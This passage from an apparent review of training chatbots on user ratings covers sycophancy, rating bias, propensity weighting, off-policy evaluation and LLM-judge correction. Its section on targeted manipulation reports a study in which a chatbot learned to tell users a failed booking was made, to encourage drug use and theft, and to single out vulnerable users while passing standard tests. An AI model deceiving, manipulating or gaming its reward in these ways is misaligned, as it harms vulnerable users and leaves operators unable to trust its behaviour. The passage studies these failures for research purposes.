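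A possible remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the simple case, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the gap and keep the rate at 20%. The operator needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, and training may also teach the chatbot to exploit the detector's mistakes.

These reward models learned from comparisons, but Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, as with a thumbs button. They reason that people favour answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test the conjecture, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed.

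In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly replies validated the user in three sets of human comparisons. For each set, they took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more validating reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less validating one. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, this margin was +23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's users, +3.4 among crowdworkers who judged replies as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 among annotators in a project on diverse values. These results fit the conjecture. Over all claims, however, the crowdworkers' margin was larger than the users' (10.6 points against 8.6), and much of this preference was for agreeing with true claims.

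Sycophancy can also arise without user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it after each stage of training in three open models. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This fits the theory, in which preference training can either increase or reduce sycophancy, but removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training is unlikely to eliminate it.

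### Manipulating the few users who reward it

Training a chatbot to win approval can lead to worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They collected conversations, labelled the best-rated as desirable and the worst-rated as undesirable, trained the chatbot on them with KTO, and repeated the process with the new chatbot.

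The chatbot already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, it had learned to exploit its raters. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users their table was reserved, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political views.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then ran the therapy conversations with a mix of users in which only 2% were open to manipulation, and gave the chatbot notes on each user's character. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give everyone else sensible advice.

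A chatbot trained on user ratings can learn to target vulnerable users even if they are a small minority. In an invented example, 98% of users rate honest advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.1, while the vulnerable 2% rate honest advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9. Giving everyone honest advice averages 0.790, and encouraging everyone averages 0.116. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving the rest honest advice averages 0.802. Training therefore favours the targeted policy, and an operator who watches the average rating sees a slight improvement.

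Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked well. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about reservations and instead talked users out of booking. In the therapy and political tasks, it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

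Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no problems in the trained chatbots. The version that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as before training. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not remove the harm.

The simulated users rewarded manipulation because the researchers had instructed them to, so the study doesn't show how many real people would do so. It does show that a chatbot can pick out such people, if they exist, from clues in the conversation. By the time of the GPT-4o update, ChatGPT's memory could already supply some of these clues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models, without further training.

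### Which methods are exposed

Three different faults can produce these results, and they don't affect all uses of a log equally.

Users may approve of the wrong thing. In the simulated booking task, the ratings matched what users felt but still rewarded a lie. Direct user rewards and reward models both pass this error on to the chatbot, and predicting the ratings more accurately doesn't help. Reference scoring has the same problem if the operator uses ratings to choose the pseudo-references, but imitation limits the effect. Since "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, the share of hearted replies containing it should be about twice the share among all replies. If goodbyes were as common in Meta's log as in the original chatbot's replies, that would be about 1.4% of hearted replies. A system that closely imitated those replies would use "bye" about that often, whereas the chatbot trained on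 the heart classifier used it in 2.8% of replies.

A reward model may also give the wrong scores to replies that nobody rated, as the star model did when its scores hardly changed after words were shuffled. This happens mainly with estimated rewards, although a scoring formula can also be wrong about new outputs. Direct rewards never score an unrated reply, but the chatbot can still learn a phrase that users liked in one conversation and repeat it in others where it doesn't fit. A live test can show whether the problem is the reward model or what users approve of. The reward model is wrong if the predicted rating rises and users' ratings don't. If both rise and the replies are worse by some independent standard, users are rewarding the wrong thing.

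The remaining fault occurs when one reward outweighs the others in the mixture. It can arise with any of the three methods once an operator combines rewards, and it is the fault OpenAI emphasised. The nominal weights are a poor guide to which reward has the most influence. A reward with a weight of 0.1 whose scores differ by 10 points between replies has more influence than one with a weight of 0.7 whose scores differ by 1. Operators can train several versions with different weights, as Meta did, and see what gets worse. This limits the damage from misplaced approval but does not correct it.

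### Are annotators a better source?

Meta justified using hearts by arguing that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from users'. Annotators also don't have to use the answers they rate. An annotator who only reads suggested code may not find out whether it works, as a user who runs it would.

Some evidence suggests that users notice problems other judges miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took users' complaints from real chatbot conversations and had a large and a small language model revise the faulty replies, with and without seeing the complaint. The large model resolved 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it, while the small model resolved 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong language model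 acting as judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

However, another model decided whether each problem had been resolved, and its decisions on the real conversations agreed only weakly with human checks. The judges that missed the fixes were also language models. And a typed complaint explains what is wrong, which a thumbs down doesn't.

Training on annotators' preferences can also go wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a version of Meta's character chatbots that scored too well on a reward model trained on such preferences. The reward model rated its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

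Annotators have one clear advantage over users. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. When a user rates the reply, the chatbot may have the whole conversation and notes from earlier ones.

Meta used reactions more cautiously in its character chatbots. It tried to predict five user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation, but the data stayed noisy despite heavy filtering. Meta kept only the predictions of thumbs up and continued conversation, and used them to help select replies for supervised training. Annotators' preferences were the main reward. *CharacterFlywheel* calls using such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

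## How can one tell whether a system trained on ratings has improved?

The average rating, the obvious measure of whether a new system has improved, can be badly wrong because the users who rate are not typical of all users. It is also available only after release, so an operator cannot use it to test a system beforehand.

### Who rates

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 80% of them are satisfied. Of the 8,000 satisfied users, 1% press thumbs up, which gives 80 ratings. Of the 2,000 dissatisfied users, 5% press thumbs down, which gives 100. Only 44% of the logged ratings are therefore positive. Statisticians call such ratings missing not at random, because the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. Data from a million more users would make the 44% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 80%.

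If response rates stay the same, the logged share of satisfied ratings is biased but still rises and falls with true satisfaction. Raising true satisfaction from 80% to 85% would raise the logged share from 44% to 53%. But a new version can also change who rates. If satisfied users become twice as likely to press the button, perhaps because the chatbot's tone is warmer, the logged share rises from 44% to 62% with no change in satisfaction.

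### Weighting ratings by the chance of getting them

Recommender systems usually have the opposite bias, because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this with inverse propensity scoring, which weights each rating by 1/propensity. The propensity is the probability that a particular rating enters the log, which depends on the user as well as the system.

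In the chatbot example, a thumbs up has a propensity of 0.01, so each one represents 100 satisfied users. A thumbs down has a propensity of 0.05, so each one represents 20 dissatisfied users. The 80 positive ratings therefore represent 8,000 users and the 100 negative ratings represent 2,000, which gives the true satisfaction rate of 80%.

To test the correction, Schnabel and colleagues filled in all the missing ratings in a public film dataset so that they could calculate the true error of any predictions. They then revealed about 5% of the ratings, making low ones less likely to appear. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. Across the full dataset, the first set was worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. On the revealed ratings, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the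 first set looked better, because few one-star ratings had been revealed. Weighting the revealed ratings by propensity gave the correct errors of 0.102 and 0.026.

The correction also helped in training. On song ratings from Yahoo, it reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 1.89 to 0.99. On ratings of coats from a simulated shop, the error fell from 1.20 to 1.09. Both test sets consisted of ratings for randomly chosen items.

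An operator rarely knows the propensities and has to estimate them. For the songs, Schnabel and colleagues used Bayes' rule, which in the chatbot example reads

P(rates | satisfied) = P(satisfied | rates) × P(rates) / P(satisfied) = 0.444 × 0.018 / 0.8 = 0.01

The log supplies the first two numbers on the right, but P(satisfied) has to come from a small random sample. That sample already shows how many users are satisfied. The propensities are useful for estimating what the sample is too small to measure, such as a reward model's accuracy on each type of input.

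For the coats, the researchers instead predicted which customers would rate which coats from facts such as the customer's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. This method needs no random sample, but it works only if those facts explain the differences in who rates. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, a 2023 paper, describes later methods that again use a few unbiased ratings, this time to correct the estimated propensities.

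### Why the log cannot supply the response rates

In the chatbot's log, 80 of 10,000 users pressed thumbs up and 100 pressed thumbs down. Very different combinations of three unknowns fit these counts exactly: the share of users who were satisfied, the response rate of satisfied users, and the response rate of dissatisfied users.

| Satisfied users | Share of them who rate | Share of dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
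|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 80 | 100 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 2% | 80 | 100 |
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% | 80 | 100 |

Morandi and Viswanathan tested how well outside knowledge can close this gap. They took 20,000 replies from UltraFeedback and counted a reply as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. They grouped the replies by topic, dropped about half because they fitted no topic, and simulated sparse feedback on the rest. In the simulation, dissatisfied users were more likely to respond, by a factor that varied between topics up to a set maximum. The table shows how many percentage points each of three estimates was from the true share of good replies, which was 62.5%.

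| Maximum factor | Plain average of the ratings | Model with weak assumptions | Model with assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the range for the plain average as 25 to 43 points, but the range in its results starts at 2.5 points. With a maximum factor of 10, every statistical model without outside knowledge was off by 22 to 33 points. The successful model assumed that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, and it allowed some leeway around both numbers.

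This assumption suited the simulation well because the simulated response rates of satisfied users ranged evenly from 2% to 12%, averaging exactly 7%. A real operator's guess could be much further off. When the two groups were equally likely to respond, the assumption made the estimate worse than the plain average. The model's estimates were also very uncertain, with 95% intervals typically 40 points wide.

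A model can fit the logged ratings well and still give the wrong estimate. One model assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often within a topic. It predicted the logged counts about as well as the successful model, but its 95% interval missed the true value in all 50 simulation runs. Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a real deployment in which the raw ratings put quality at 34% and the corrected figure was 83%. That comparison comes from an earlier filing that Morandi co-wrote, so it isn't independent evidence.

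### Estimating a new system's value from an old log

Even if every user rated, the log would contain ratings of only the old system's outputs. Off-policy evaluation uses these ratings to estimate how well a new system would do. It can use the same formulas as training, including inverse propensity scoring and the doubly robust estimate.

Lawrence and colleagues checked such estimates in their translation simulations. The old system sampled translations of 10,000 sentences, so the propensities were valid. From this log, they estimated the BLEU score of a better system, the one tuned on human references, and compared the estimate with that system's real score. The table gives the average error in BLEU points over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

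| Estimate | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised propensity scoring | +4.00 (0.64) | −7.78 (0.97) |
| Doubly robust | +7.98 (3.83) | +6.63 (4.13) |
| Doubly robust, optimal scaling | +6.07 (2.06) | +0.95 (2.33) |

On the test sets, the better system beat the old one by only 2.8 BLEU. Five of the six errors are larger than that, and the sixth comes from runs that varied by almost as much. Self-normalised scoring on news was the most misleading, because its five runs all gave similar scores that were nearly eight points too low. An operator who trusted it would probably have rejected the better system.

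These errors don't cancel when the operator compares the two systems. The old system's score is the average of the logged ratings, so all the error is in the new system's score. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that standard off-policy evaluation can be applied to translation when the old system samples its outputs. However, errors this large make it unsuitable for deciding whether to release the new system. Similar formulas still improved translation when used for training, probably because training requires identifying which changes help, not measuring exactly how good the result is.

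Propensity weights are harder to use with long outputs because the weights can vary so much that a few replies determine the whole estimate. If a new language model gives each word of a 50-word reply a probability 10% higher than the old model did, the weight of that reply is 1.1^50, or about 117. If each probability is 10% lower, the weight is about 0.005.

Some recent methods are designed to avoid weighting whole texts. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) treats the choice of prompt as the decision to evaluate, so the operator needs the probability of each prompt rather than of each sentence. Its estimates can still be biased if the old system never used some prompts. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on logged interactions and runs the new agent inside it. This removes the need for weights, but the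 accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

Jin and Syrgkanis also avoid such weights, by combining a small randomised experiment with new outputs generated from stored inputs. Their proof requires the new outputs to be the kind that could have occurred in the experiment, so it gives no guarantee for a system that writes in ways no participant saw. It also covers only single replies, not conversations in which the user's reactions affect what comes next.

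### Correcting an automatic judge with a few human ratings

Running a new system on 10,000 stored inputs is cheap, but having people rate 10,000 outputs is not. An automatic judge, such as a language model or a reward model, can score them all, though with errors of its own. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human ratings to measure the judge's average error and subtract it:

corrected average = judge's average on all outputs − (judge's average on the rated outputs − people's average on the rated outputs)

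Suppose an LLM judge gives 10,000 responses an average score of 0.80. On a random sample of 200 of them, people's scores average 0.70 and the judge's average 0.78. The judge's scores are therefore 0.08 too high on average, and the corrected average for all 10,000 is 0.72. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample sizes.

The result differs from the human average of 0.70 because the judge scored the 200 responses slightly lower than the rest, which suggests that they were slightly worse than average. This evidence deserves more weight when the judge's scores track people's closely. A refinement therefore multiplies the judge's scores by a weight λ, which gives 0.70 + λ × (0.80 − 0.78). If the judge's scores don't track people's, λ is near 0 and the estimate stays close to the human average.

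The 200 responses must be a random sample. If they were responses that users had complained about, people might give them an average of 0.40 and the judge 0.60. The correction would then be 0.20 and the result 0.60. That correction would be too large, because the judge makes larger errors on these responses than on typical ones. An operator can't use logged user ratings as the human sample for the same reason. Users chose what to rate, so the correction would reintroduce the selection bias.

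#### How many human ratings a judge saves

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses a formula for how many human ratings the combination is worth:

effective ratings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human ratings, N is the total number of outputs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. If people rate 200 of 10,000 outputs, those ratings combined with the judge's scores are as informative as about 329 human ratings when ρ² is 0.4, and about 249 when it is 0.2. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

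Arawjo also simulated what happens when researchers skip the correction. A standard test should report a difference between two equally good systems only 5% of the time. With raw judge scores, false positives were much more common. On rating scales, they were most likely when the judge's agreement with people was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because when a judge has little random error, even a small consistent bias, such as scoring longer replies higher, looks statistically significant. With the correction, the false positive rate stayed close to 5%.

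Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human ratings for each system and not using them to improve the judge. A judge adjusted to match those ratings will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, so the correction will be too small.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) used the correction to compare pairs of translation systems on six datasets from WMT, the annual translation evaluation campaign. It ranks metrics by the share of human ratings each one saves, which is approximately the squared correlation between human and metric score differences. If the squared correlation is 0.4, researchers can reach the same precision with about 40% fewer rated segments. Because the correlation is squared, even a metric that consistently scores the worse translation higher can save ratings. Having people rate both systems' translations of the same sentences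 was generally more efficient than using different sentences for each system.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) compared such a prediction with a live test. It ranked three versions of a production search system using 100 human labels and 8,400 judgements by a language model. The corrected estimates put the versions in the same order as the live test, in which the best version raised daily sales by 4.07%. The language model's uncorrected scores could not separate the versions because they were too high for all three. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

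### Why the training reward cannot be the test

An operator can't tell whether a system has improved by measuring it with the reward it was trained on, though that would be easier. This is true for all three kinds of reward, even on inputs kept out of training. Testing on those inputs can reveal whether the system has memorised its training data, but not whether the reward measures the right thing.

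With direct user rewards, a new system's measured value depends only on the probabilities it gives to old outputs. Any other output it would show users has no rating, so it doesn't affect the measured value.

With a pseudo-reference, a perfect copy of the old system would get the best possible score. The test measures similarity to the old system, so it can't detect an improvement on it.

An estimated reward still contains the errors that training exploits, and on eBay it rose while the translations needed more edits.

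#### Metric interference in translation

Translation researchers have the same problem with automatic metrics. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call it metric interference, which occurs when researchers evaluate a system with a metric that also influenced it, or with a related metric. They studied a method in which a system writes 20 translations of a sentence and a metric chooses the one most similar to the others. The table shows how this method changed a 7-billion-parameter model's scores for translation from English into Chinese. COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics, and higher scores are better for every metric shown.

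| How the system chose its translation | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| COMET chose | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT chose | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

When each neural metric was used to choose the translations, its own score clearly improved, while the other two scores fell. The same happened with a language model used as a judge. When Prometheus 2 chose the Chinese-to-English translations, its average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

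Human judgements from the 2024 WMT campaign are better evidence of which metric is right than the scores alone, since BLEU penalises good paraphrases. Automatic metrics ranked a system that used COMET to choose its translations first on all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not rank it first on all of them.

Switching to another metric, the usual remedy, didn't help much here. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric's ranking of that system against its competitors matched human rankings. COMET scored 0.828, while two other trained metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, scored 0.820 and 0.822. These metrics were trained on similar data, so they tend to make the same errors. The researchers' correction uses other metrics' scores to predict the score COMET would have given, based on a relationship learned from outputs that COMET had not influenced. It also reached 0.828, though it did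 slightly better than COMET when the competitors were strong.

Interference was weaker when a metric was used only to select training data. A model trained on 80,000 examples selected with COMETKiwi, a metric that needs no reference, scored 26.2 BLEU, compared with 21.7 for a random 80,000. Scores on all the other metrics improved too, which suggests a real gain, although each metric still tended to favour the model trained on the data it was used to select.

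The organisers of the 2025 WMT campaign warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among translations, and said that a human ranking would replace it (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). For the official evaluation, professional annotators marked errors in the translations (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

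### What a live comparison settles

In a live comparison, or A/B test, the operator randomly assigns users to the old or the new system. The two groups of users then differ only by chance, and users see and rate the new system's own outputs. The test therefore requires no propensities for old outputs, no reward model and no assumption about what unrated translations are worth. It directly measures how the change affects any outcome the operator records.

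Even when users are randomly assigned to the old or new version, they still choose whether to rate it. If the new version makes satisfied users more likely to leave a rating, its ratings will improve even if satisfaction doesn't. An operator can reduce this problem by asking a random sample of users in both groups for a rating, though some won't answer, or by recording an outcome that doesn't depend on ratings, such as whether a customer reopened a support ticket.

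Sparse ratings also make live tests slow. In the chatbot example, an increase in satisfaction from 80% to 82% would raise the positive share of ratings from 44.4% to 47.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, the operator needs about 3,700 ratings for each version. With fewer than two ratings per 100 users, the test would need more than 200,000 users per version.

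A short test can also miss effects that take months to appear. Meta's heart classifier predicted the results of live tests with a correlation of 0.95, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* cautions that long-term signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to model. A live test also doesn't show whether the responses users like are good ones. The people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it.

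Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) compared ways for a deployed health coach to use its tools. Heavy tool use for everyone gave the highest average reward, but the estimates indicated that it harmed users with low literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. These estimates may be biased because the system had not stored its propensities and the researchers had to reconstruct them. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for each type of user. Random assignment would remove the need for propensities, but the operator would still have to know which groups to look at.
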